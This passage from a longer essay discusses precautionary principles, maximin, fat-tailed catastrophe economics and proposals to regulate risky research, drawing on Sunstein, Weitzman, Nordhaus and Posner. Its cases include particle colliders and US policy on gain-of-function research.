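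Sunstein concedes that extinction may be worse than any harm a precaution could cause. That seems right for most precautions, since people survive a wasted investment and can make a better one. But a precaution can also create a danger as large as the one it is meant to prevent. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that equipment that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

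### Giving catastrophes special attention

The second principle applies to extreme harm, reversible or not. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for taking precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons.

One reason given for a special rule for worst cases is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A yearly chance of one in a million that a billion people will die sounds negligible, but it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. This reason supports only a correctly done cost-benefit analysis.

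Sunstein also expects politicians to delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and brings benefits in the distant future. New Orleans is a good example. An official there had about a 1.3 percent chance of facing the flood during a four-year term, based on the Army Corps of Engineers' estimate of the yearly risk, so money spent on levees would almost certainly have benefited somebody else. A rule that favors precaution can offset this bias, though nobody has shown how strong the rule should be.

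The remaining reason is the difference between risk and uncertainty. Under uncertainty, there is no probability to use in a cost-benefit analysis, so a more careful analysis doesn't solve the problem. Sunstein applied the principle to avian flu, genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism as well as climate change. Giving worst cases special attention does not settle how much to spend on protection. Precautions also have worst cases, and a regulator has to consider those too in order to judge either option correctly. Strict rules on modified crops, for example, could deprive very poor people of cheap food.

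### The one percent doctrine

The American government adopted something like a catastrophe principle for terrorism. *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* recounts that the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney in November 2001 that Pakistani nuclear scientists might have met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney answered that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) gave the policy its name.

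Sunstein saw this as a precautionary principle for terrorism. He thought it was open to the same objection as other precautionary principles, which is that the response may also be dangerous. He noted that Al Gore's argument about climate change had the same form, although Gore thought the chance of disaster was well over 1 percent.

Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty exaggerates the expected loss a hundredfold. Suppose that an attack would kill 100,000 people and that a war to prevent it would kill 5,000. If the attack is certain, the war saves a net 95,000 lives. If the attack has a 1 percent chance of happening, the war prevents 1,000 expected deaths and causes 5,000. An official who consistently treated 1 percent chances as certainties also could not fight the war if it had a 1 percent chance of leading to a greater disaster.

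Cheney was right that a small chance of a nuclear attack deserves a large effort. At a 1 percent probability, the same hypothetical attack would justify any measure that causes fewer than 1,000 deaths or costs less than their equivalent in money, which is enough to justify extensive intelligence and police work.

### When only a range is known

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks what regulators should do when, unlike Cheney, they have no number for the probability. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk from uncertainty. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, in which nobody can say anything about the probability, from bounded uncertainty, in which the probability lies within a range but nobody can say where.

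Bounded uncertainty is often manageable. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It resembles Posner's inverse method, which also requires knowing only whether an unknown quantity lies above or below a threshold.

RHIC is a case of bounded uncertainty because physicists published upper bounds on the risk. With Posner's other figures, the collider's expected benefits equal its expected costs at a yearly risk of about 1 in 12 million. Brookhaven's tightest revised bound, 1 in 500 billion, is below that breakeven point, so the benefits exceed the costs at every risk within the bound. If the upper bound is instead 1 in 5 million, the breakeven point falls inside the range, and the method can't determine whether the benefits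 exceed the costs.

The principle of insufficient reason, an old way around the difficulty, treats every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to favor one. Sunstein says that surveys he reported in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* gave some evidence that people follow it. He rejects it as arbitrary, since a lack of reasons to favor one outcome doesn't show that all are equally likely. The answer also depends on how someone lists the outcomes. If the only outcomes listed for a collider are that it destroys the Earth or doesn't, the principle gives an absurd 50 percent chance of destruction. Listing nine different harmless results instead of one lowers the chance to 10 percent, which is still absurd.

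### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without considering probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in 2006 with an offer of money that carries a risk of being shot, and Sunstein adds two examples of his own.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Choice under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner: A | Receive $100 | Be shot | |
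| Gardiner: B | Receive $50 | A slap on the wrist | B |
| Sunstein: first option | 10 | −5 | First option |
| Sunstein: second option | 15 | −6 | |
| Technology: allow it | Gain $2 billion a year | Lose $10 million a year | |
| Technology: ban it | 0 | 0 | Ban it |

In Gardiner's example the rule seems wise, because it costs at most $50 to avoid any chance of being shot. It looks worse in the next pair, where it gives up a possible 5 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In the last pair it forbids a technology that might be worth billions to avoid a loss that would barely affect a large economy.

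John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, recommended it only for some choices. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he used it for people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. He thought it reasonable when three conditions hold together: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

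Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and argued that climate change and genetically modified crops meet them. The political theorist Jon Elster had made a similar argument against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein says the examples of modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date. This is a reason for caution about the rule too, because Elster dismissed solar, wind and water power as too doubtful to be more than interesting side options, which Sunstein notes was itself a judgment about probability.

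Gardiner adds that a threat must be credible before the rule applies, which keeps maximin from forbidding every activity that someone can imagine ending in disaster. But a person who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has judged its probability to be very low. Whether maximin forbids the collider depends on that judgment. Losing the Earth is plainly unacceptable, and many people outside physics might care little about what RHIC could discover, so the rule forbids the collider if a strangelet disaster is a credible threat. The Brookhaven physicists would say that it is not, and settling the question requires the same evidence about probability as before.

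### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is that the rule is trivial. If removing an unknown danger of catastrophe costs a dollar, people should obviously pay it, and they don't need a theory to see that. Real precautions cost much more. Sunstein denies that governments can care "very little, if anything" about what they would give up to eliminate the worst cases of climate change, because higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment. Gardiner's answer for climate change is that the world economy can manage the cost. Even if that is true, a manageable cost can still matter. To make maximin useful, its defenders have to drop Rawls's condition about gains and defend the rule in cases where it is expensive.

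The economists Kenneth Arrow, John Harsanyi and Richard Musgrave raised a second objection in the 1970s, that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks the second, which seems crazy.

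Sunstein replies that the example supplies probabilities, while maximin is a rule for cases without them. He grants that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin can still require a government to eliminate that risk at any price. Even under pure uncertainty, his reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because maximin selects the cautious option whether it costs a dollar or a trillion dollars, and not knowing the probabilities doesn't explain why the cost should be irrelevant.

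Milton Friedman and other economists rejected the premise that uncertainty exists. Following the statistician L. J. Savage, Friedman held that analysts may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Someone who accepts an even bet on rain acts as though its probability is at least one half. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A person who would win $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and lose $1,000 for drawing a green one may agree to draw, but an observer learns nothing from that choice about what the urn contains.

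Sunstein is right that a choice is not evidence about the world. His answer is less convincing against the view that people should assign probabilities even when the evidence is poor. A government has to decide whether to run a collider, and it needs some rough weights if it wants its decisions about different dangers to be consistent. Posner's 1 in 10 million is one such weight, which can help keep decisions consistent but is not evidence of how dangerous the collider is.

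Sunstein largely accepts the last objection, that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators have records of food poisoning, workplace accidents and air pollution, and elsewhere they can often give a range, such as a 2 to 30 percent chance that climate change or a pandemic will be catastrophic. He replies only that exotic cases do arise and that people face some now. Strangelets are close to such a case for anyone who doubts the physicists' assumptions, because Jaffe and colleagues' bound rules out nothing if both their assumptions about iron and energy are rejected.

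### Sunstein's later position

Sunstein's general opinion of maximin was still low when he returned to it. The abstract that Harvard publishes for Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. The journal's own abstract of *Maximin* softens this to "not a good idea". Both list four conditions under which the rule becomes attractive:

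1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. They are highly improbable, but so bad that their expected value justifies eliminating them.
3. Nobody can assign probabilities.
4. The probability distribution has a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes become unlikely only slowly as they grow worse.

Under the first two conditions, maximin adds nothing to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which may already favor the precaution. The case for a separate rule therefore depends on uncertainty and fat tails. Sunstein sees a problem with relying on either when the precaution is very expensive or eliminates very large gains.

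The year after the article, Sunstein put more weight in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) on cases where maximin may be necessary because officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. By 2024 he was recommending that regulators do a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin, asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by avoiding it. He thinks they can often answer both questions without probabilities.

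Some arithmetic on his own examples suggests that probabilities come back in. Let $p$ be the chance of the worse outcome, and assume that it is the same for both of the options with payoffs of 10 or −5 and 15 or −6. The second is better on average if

$$15(1-p) - 6p > 10(1-p) - 5p,$$

which is true whenever $p$ is below 5/6. For the technology that might gain $2 billion or lose $10 million, a ban is better only if the chance of the bad outcome is above 99.5 percent. Sunstein's advice works in these cases because almost any plausible probability gives the same answer. It is less help with the collider, because the physicists' upper bounds on the risk fall on both sides of the breakeven point, and the answer depends on which of their assumptions a regulator accepts.

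His other argument against a general rule is that budgets are limited. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it will spend heavily on the catastrophes and might have nothing left for dangers that will almost certainly harm it. For indirect support, he cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how people choose rules for dividing goods. Most participants rejected both Rawls's principle and the highest possible average, preferring a high average with a guaranteed minimum for everyone. However, they were choosing how to divide goods among people, and extinction would leave no one to receive them.

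He also warns that precautions can eliminate "miracles". Rowell, in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020), notes that scholars had written a great deal about managing worst cases and nothing comparable about extreme good fortune, such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne disease. If nobody knows the probability of either extreme, it seems unfair to count only the bad one. But a society can't recover from destroying itself, whereas it can usually still develop a delayed cure later, though people will die in the meantime.

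Sunstein ends by accepting strong protective measures against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he lists artificial intelligence as a possible case. He says such measures will help people sleep at night, and if they turn out to be excessive, "so be it". This departs from his earlier claim that the precautionary principle led nowhere, although he still offers no formula for choosing between sets of dangers. He describes his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists. They may not be able to help much yet, since decision science has no consensus method for catastrophes of unknown probability, according to Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), though it has advanced beyond the White House's vague guidance of 2003.

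### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Maximin requires a worst case, and some dangers don't have an obvious one. Warming of 6°C would be terrible, 10°C would be worse, and there is no clear point at which to stop. The analysis then depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse. Under a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, they fall so fast that an analyst can ignore the extremes. Fat tails, where probabilities fall more slowly, are common in systems whose parts feed back on one another, such as the climate.

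Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite.

1. Let consumption be 1 today and an uncertain amount $C$ in the future. As in Ramsey's formula, an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people, and its worth is $C^{-\eta}$. If $\eta = 2$ and consumption falls to a tenth, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as today.
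2. The amount of consumption that society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is then
$$M = \beta\, E\!\left[C^{-\eta}\right],$$
where $E$ means the average over all possible futures and $\beta$ allows for pure time preference.
3. Write $C = e^{-z}$, so that a larger $z$ means a larger loss. If $f(z)$ is the probability density of a loss of size $z$, then
$$M = \beta \int e^{\eta z} f(z)\,dz.$$
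4. On a bell curve, $f(z)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures its spread. That is faster than $e^{\eta z}$ grows, so $M$ is finite.
5. With a fat tail, $f(z)$ shrinks only like a power of $z$, such as $1/z^4$. The exponential $e^{\eta z}$ eventually grows much faster than that, so each further stretch of the tail adds more than the one before, and $M$ is infinite.

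In Weitzman's argument, a fat tail can arise from uncertainty about the distribution of losses, even if the losses themselves follow a bell curve. Scientists have to estimate the curve's spread from a limited number of observations, so they can't exclude the possibility that the true spread is much wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner but never turn the distribution back into a bell curve, and scientists have the fewest observations of extreme events.

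A made-up example with $\eta = 2$ shows the effect. Both distributions give a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth, and they differ only in the outcomes worse than that. Each contribution is the probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar.

| Consumption falls to | Worth of an extra dollar | Thin-tail probability | Contribution | Fat-tail probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
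| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.00000001 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | $10^{-27}$ | almost 0 | 1 in 81,000 | 12 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | $10^{-48}$ | almost 0 | 1 in 256,000 | 391 |

With the thin tail, the total is 0.1 however many rows an analyst adds. With the fat tail, it is 0.1 after one row, 0.7 after two, 13 after three and 404 after four, and it keeps growing without limit. An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor, but the choice of floor determines the answer.

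Weitzman handled this by tying the floor to what people would pay to avoid the end of civilization, a counterpart to the value of a statistical life. He proved that $M$ grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. Since nobody knows what that payment should be, cost-benefit analysis can produce almost any result for a fat-tailed catastrophe. Posner's $600 trillion value for extinction caps the loss in a similar way.

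Weitzman roughly estimated from published climate studies that the Earth had a 5 percent chance of eventually warming by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of warming by more than 20°C. He acknowledged that his reasoning might apply to other catastrophes, and listed strangelets among them. He thought climate change was more serious than the rest, but admitted that this was little more than intuition.

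### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus responded to the dismal theorem in two papers, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that the shape of the tail matters but thought the theorem applied only in limited conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Economists use the formula $C^{-\eta}$ for this value because it describes ordinary changes in income reasonably well. But the theorem depends on what the formula implies near zero, where they have no observations of how people value consumption.

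Nordhaus also objected that a society with such preferences would give up almost everything it has to remove a vanishingly small chance of losing all consumption. No society acts this way, and people accept small risks of death every day for modest gains.

He then tried extreme assumptions in DICE, his computer model of the climate and the economy. Catastrophe occurred only when the climate was extremely sensitive to greenhouse gases, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments failed to cut emissions as the evidence came in. If governments can learn and respond, they can avoid much of the tail risk. This is option value again, and it helps only with disasters that develop slowly enough for people to react, so it would not help with a strangelet.

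Weitzman replied in 2011 that his argument didn't depend on the infinity. Any sensible limit makes the expected loss finite, but the result can still change enormously with assumptions that nobody can check. The example above supports him, because moving the floor from a tenth of today's consumption to a hundredth multiplies the total by seven. With better evidence about the climate, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the Earth by 2 to 5°C. That makes the most extreme warming look less likely than it did in 2009, though the range gives little information about how fast the probabilities fall outside it.

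Nordhaus's objection to unlimited losses is persuasive in the case of colliders. If extinction has an infinite cost, then even Mangano's figure of $10^{-40}$ for the probability of a black-hole disaster outweighs everything the LHC could discover. But closing the LHC might also, with some equally tiny probability, deprive humanity of knowledge it will need to survive another danger, and that loss would be infinite too. A government can compare the two only if it gives extinction a finite price, and proposed prices vary widely, with Walsh's $150 quintillion being 250,000 times Posner's $600 trillion.

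## Proposals to regulate basic research

If a government adopts a price or rule for worst cases, someone has to apply it to particular experiments. The director of Brookhaven chose the four physicists who assessed the laboratory's machine. Posner objected to this kind of arrangement in principle. Hemel quotes his view that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists", and Posner's chapter on remedies, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, starts from the same premise. Posner wanted lawyers, economists and other social scientists to share the job with physical scientists, and he did not want to leave it to politicians who know no science. He proposed several new institutions and rules.

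### Scientists as judges of their own work

Posner distrusts scientists partly because of their own interests. In Stone's account of the argument, the Brookhaven assessors stood to gain prestige, better careers and personal satisfaction if RHIC succeeded, and they even hoped it would produce a strangelet. Stone calls this hope paradoxical, but a positively charged strangelet would have been harmless and a major discovery. The hope still gave the assessors a reason to want the experiment to run.

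Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, held that a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind as much power over it as possible. Someone with that outlook may treat a safety question as an obstacle. Fischhoff, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a cynic's version of this worry, in which scientists, like anyone else, would prefer to write the rules for their own behavior and be trusted to apply them fairly.

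Arguments about scientists' self-interest are easy to misuse. Posner accepted a claim that climate scientists exaggerate the dangers of warming to win research money. Parson calls this nonsense. Cutting emissions requires spending on energy technology, and that money could well come out of the budget for climate science. A climate scientist who only wanted grants would argue that the danger was too uncertain to act on without more research.

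The evidence about Brookhaven is better because it doesn't depend on guessing motives. The safety team dropped its reassuring language about the bounds after Kent criticized it. But Kent is a physicist, so his criticism supports giving the job to experts with no stake in the experiment much more than it supports putting lawyers in charge.

### What Posner proposed

Stone stresses that Posner offered his proposals for discussion and did not expect anyone to adopt them immediately. The proposals differ greatly in how much power they would give the decision-maker.

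The mildest proposal is a center for catastrophic-risk assessment and response, whose staff would study the dangers and recommend what to do about them. Peter McCluskey (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a blog review of Posner's book, thought this was the closest Posner came to fixing the bad incentives behind the neglect of catastrophic risk. The center would have a reason to convince people that the risks were real, because its existence would depend on it. That would also bias it toward alarm, but the bias would do limited damage if the center could only advise.

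*Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) later proposed doing similar work through the existing American regulatory process. The White House office that reviews federal regulations would oversee the reviews with an interagency group, and the public would have at least one chance to comment. The reviewers would look for measures that pass a cost-benefit test, including regulations, research subsidies and new legislation. Livermore thinks that cost-benefit analysis has had little influence on catastrophic risk mainly for procedural reasons, not because of flaws in the method. This explanation is plausible for asteroids but less so for colliders, where the result depends on a probability that physicists dispute.

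The most powerful institution Posner proposes is a federal review board. According to a critical review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe*, the board would forbid any research that poses an "undue risk" to human survival. How strict this would be depends on the meaning of "undue". If it means that the expected loss is greater than the expected benefit, RHIC would be allowed, by Posner's figures, at any yearly risk below about 1 in 12 million. If it means a fixed ceiling like the one Kent derived from rules for nuclear waste, the limit would be about $10^{-15}$ a year, which is more than 80 million times lower, and none of the published cosmic-ray bounds would satisfy it.

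A board could also order a delay instead of a ban. Brookhaven was planning an upgrade, RHIC-II, that would make particles collide up to 40 times as often. Posner conceded that the numbers were too uncertain for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so he used what he called the tolerable-windows approach to seek a level of precaution that was neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. He concluded that Brookhaven should postpone the upgrade while physicists did more research, and he hoped that neutral experts would analyze its costs and benefits before anyone decided on the funding.

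The reviewers describe Posner's science court differently. In Stone's account, it is a trial court for lawsuits that turn on scientific questions. Judges with training in a physical science would volunteer for its cases, and lawyers could ask for a case to go there. Instead of using a jury and ordinary questioning of witnesses, the judge would discuss the evidence at a round table with scientists chosen by some neutral procedure, then decide the facts alone. The review on Marginal Revolution describes a court of experts that would examine dangerous government research projects, which sounds more like a second review board. A trial court, unlike a review board, can act only after somebody sues. Stone cites the pages of Posner's book for each feature, so his account is probably more reliable.

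The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had already proposed a science court in the 1960s, in which scientists would argue disputed facts before other scientists and leave policy to politicians. Nobody ever tested the idea at full scale. Kates recalls in *Science Court* that he thought it worth trying, and he later took part in a similar exercise organized by the Federation of American Scientists. He observes that when scientists can't resolve their ignorance, many of them accept that ethics, law, economics or politics has to settle the matter. Many questions about collider risk are of that kind.

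Two of the proposals are international. An environmental agency under the United Nations would enforce a modified version of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Stone doubts the agency could enforce it, because no sovereign can punish a member state that disobeys. He expects more from California's emissions standards for cars, which manufacturers might adopt everywhere to avoid building two versions of each model.

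A second agency would deal with biological weapons. It would set standards for securing laboratories, keep dangerous people away from lethal germs and the training to use them, and regulate what researchers publish. Posner's main example of the danger of publication is an Australian team that accidentally created a lethal mouse virus while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice. Researchers at St. Louis University later made an even deadlier version. Both teams made their findings public, and Posner feared that a terrorist could apply the same method to a human disease.

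Access to training is harder to control because developing vaccines and cures requires biochemists, who also know how to alter germs. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) lists restrictions on what foreign students may study among the measures Posner was open to. In Stone's more qualified account, Posner opposed a complete ban because students would go to universities in other countries, and American universities and foreign relations would suffer. He thought existing limits on access to the most lethal germs were enough.

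The last proposal is to train lawyers in science, perhaps by requiring law students to show proficiency in one natural science. Posner's model was antitrust law, where few lawyers are economists but most know enough economics to work with economists. Stone finds the proposal odd because Posner had earlier argued for cutting law school from three years to two, and he notes that Posner offers no cost-benefit analysis of the extra training. The proposal would give nobody new power over research, but the courts and boards could hardly work without people who understood the evidence.

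### Can a board judge research without pricing it?

A board that compares risks with benefits has to estimate the value of an experiment before anyone performs it. Posner's evidence that particle physics has practical benefits includes PET scans, a method of making computer chips and the development of superconductors. Nobody could have estimated the value of these in advance, and a board can't use them to predict what the next collider will produce. Reason similarly objected that Posner ignored basic research that might provide remedies for catastrophes. A board that forbids an experiment may prevent a discovery that would have saved lives.

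Fischhoff suggests using economics more modestly, to frame the choice without dictating the answer. A board could ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, or how much physicists would lose by waiting a year. It can often answer such questions without putting a dollar value on the knowledge. These questions don't help when the dangerous experiment is the only way to learn something and waiting longer would not make it safer. The board would then have to decide how much risk the knowledge justifies.

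Stone's more practical doubt is that regulators may not follow cost-benefit analysis even when they have it. He cites the economists Jack Hirshleifer and J. W. Milliman, who found in 1967 that water authorities had ignored economists' advice and adopted wasteful schemes. They wanted institutions that would force administrators to learn from their errors. A board that oversees experiments with a risk of extinction can learn from near misses and needless bans, but no one would survive to learn from its approval of an experiment that caused extinction.

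### Who would control the board?

McCluskey thought Posner's science court would favor researchers. Most of the people best qualified to judge a collider work with colliders, and a court that relies on them may share their view of which risks are worth taking. The closest existing model is the federal appeals court that has heard patent cases since 1982. Posner saw no convincing evidence that it handled them better than ordinary appeals courts had, and McCluskey thought it had done much worse. He cited *Innovation and Its Discontents*, a book by the economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner, as strong evidence that special interests came to dominate the patent system after the court was created.

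The patent comparison is a fair warning about specialized courts, but it applies to some proposals more than others. Posner's judges would use a neutral procedure to choose the scientists who take part, and a board could recruit physicists from outside the field under review. Pairing the board with a center that gains from finding dangers would also help, since each would have reasons to expose the other's mistakes.

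McCluskey preferred not to create new courts. He suggested that judges weigh scientific papers by how often other researchers cite them and by the reputation of the journals. He also wanted wider use of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Neither would have helped much with RHIC. Citations reflect the opinions of the scientists whose bias is in question. No one could collect on a bet that the Earth will be destroyed, so its price would reveal little about the risk. Markets could still forecast events on which winners could collect, such as a later study weakening a safety bound.

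The review that Marginal Revolution quotes argues that only political negotiation, not expert judgment, can resolve differences in how people perceive risk, and it accuses Posner of contempt for democratic politics. It also predicts that few of his proposals would ever pass, and that if they did, public emotion would defeat the experts' recommendations. These two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because experts whom the public can overrule are still subject to democratic control.

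Congress paid for RHIC, but the public had no part in deciding what risk was acceptable. A board that Congress created, and that had to publish its reasons, would give voters more influence than they had in 1999. The complaint that such a board is undemocratic is fairer if its veto is final, because training in physics or economics does not qualify anyone to decide for everyone else how much risk to accept for the sake of knowledge.

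### The state as the larger danger

Libertarians objected to giving governments more power. Mises Daily's *Posner’s Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) argues that the state is the greatest danger to human life, and cites an estimate that governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. It notes that the Department of Energy owns RHIC and that Posner admits private companies would have little reason to build such a machine, so without public money there would be no collider and no risk from it. Posner dismissed privatization as politically unrealistic, but the review doubts that scientists are a powerful enough interest group to prevent it.

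The death toll averages 1.7 million a year, far more than the expected deaths from RHIC, which are at most 12 a year under the main European bound on its risk. But the objection depends on how much a new institution would add to the danger from governments, and a board that could only halt experiments would add very little. The objection is much stronger against the measures Posner was willing to consider for terrorism, which included pervasive surveillance, torture and collective punishment.

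The libertarian remedy of ending public funding would have stopped RHIC, but it would not stop a privately funded collider. The review concludes that if Bill Gates wanted to build one with a 1 in 100 billion chance of destroying the Earth, he probably should not have the right to, because he could not confine the harm to people who had consented. This conclusion accepts the main point behind Posner's board, that somebody must be able to stop an experiment that endangers everyone.

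McCluskey makes a narrower argument about international agencies. When there are many governments, people can leave a bad one or copy a better one, but a single world agency would have a monopoly. This is a real drawback for most kinds of regulation. But competition between governments doesn't protect anyone from extinction, because the least careful country determines the risk for all the others.

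### Freedom of inquiry and the kind of society people want

Some scientists think a free society must leave research alone, except for limits researchers set for themselves. Their usual example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. Parson thinks the scientists' view may well be false and that they don't admit how far it serves their interests. He also points out that civil liberties depend on preventing catastrophes, because a terrorist attack that killed millions would lead to much harsher restrictions than any Posner suggested.

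However, Parson thought Posner made the opposite mistake by treating the harm to liberty lightly. Advocates of security had not shown that they could be trusted to limit freedom no more than necessary. A proper debate about germs would involve details that could help terrorists, so part of it would have to be secret, and Parson saw no obvious way to make a secret process fair to both sides. Posner preferred to weigh liberty against security case by case, but McCluskey gave a reason to protect liberty with firm rules instead. People with limited judgment may make a series of small exceptions that they would never have accepted all at once.

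Parson sees a different issue with colliders, because the danger comes from the investigation itself, not from any use of the results. Giving up a whole line of research would be a choice about what kind of society to be. Some people regard the pursuit of fundamental knowledge, and the power that comes with it, as one of humanity's noblest aims. Others might see restraint as a sign of maturity and want people to work toward justice, beauty or spiritual life instead. The first group could see that restraint as a return to superstition.

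Parson argues that adding up what individuals would pay cannot settle whether to run a collider. Individuals can't choose separately, since one collider exposes everyone to the same risk, and the choice will shape societies long after the people who made it have died. Parson also notes that America and Europe both went ahead with their colliders, although Posner thought they clearly should not.

Parson's argument is persuasive about giving up particle physics as a whole, but most decisions are smaller. A one-year delay, or a requirement that independent physicists check the safety report, doesn't commit a society to any view of its destiny. Parson concedes that the decision might be easy if a government could separate one case from the broad choice between exploration and prudence, and a board would mostly handle cases of that kind.

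### Where control is feasible

Parson's comparison of the dangers shows that some kinds of research are much easier to control than others. The table compares colliders with biological research that could produce a weapon.

| | Colliders | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | A few very expensive public machines | Suitable laboratories in dozens of countries |
| Practical uses | Remote | Closely tied to beneficial uses |
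| Main way to reduce the risk | Stop or restrict the experiments | Restrict scientific freedom and civil liberties |
| Feasibility of control | High | Controlling the knowledge is close to impossible |
| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Below 1 in 500 million (main European bound) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |

The last two rows pose a problem for Posner. A government can easily stop a collider but has little control over the other danger, which is probably far larger. Stone adds that countries have little reason to restrict biological research on their own, because other countries can continue it and benefit. This is why Posner wanted an international agency. But without the power to punish, the agency would need countries to cooperate voluntarily, and it was proposed because they were not doing so.

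### The test of gain-of-function research

American policy on gain-of-function research shows how some of these ideas have worked in practice. This research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the controversy is about experiments that make a germ deadlier or more contagious. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The American government had helped fund both projects. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The board had reviewed the work only after the experiments were finished, and it had no power to forbid publication.

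In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them.

During the pause, the government paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for something close to the neutral analysis that Posner had wanted for RHIC-II. The firm's report, more than a thousand pages long, gave numerical estimates of the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. Posner had faced the same difficulty in putting a value on RHIC, for which he made a "wild guess."

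Experts also disagreed about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an accident should start an outbreak less than once in tens of billions of years. These estimates differed greatly even though, unlike the strangelet estimates, they could be based on records of real laboratory infections.

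The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a committee to review the most dangerous proposals. Its test resembled "undue risk" but was more detailed, requiring that the possible benefits to society justify the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The committee could only advise the funding agency, usually the NIH, which also decided which proposals to send to it. The committee reviewed just three projects in its first few years, and the department did not publish its members' names. An agency whose purpose is to support research controlled what the reviewers saw, which is close to what McCluskey had feared from a science court.

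The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that replaced this approach. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that lack adequate oversight. It suspended such funding everywhere else until the White House science office wrote a new policy, and gave the office 120 days to do so. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order contains no cost-benefit analysis. The complaint about rule by experts does not apply to the decision itself, since an elected president made it, but scientists then had to work out which research counted as "dangerous". By that summer the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might qualify, including studies of tuberculosis.

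All these measures rely mainly on the power to withhold federal money. That power could have stopped RHIC, but it doesn't cover biology laboratories funded privately or by foreign governments. The 2025 order called for a separate strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws where existing powers fall short.

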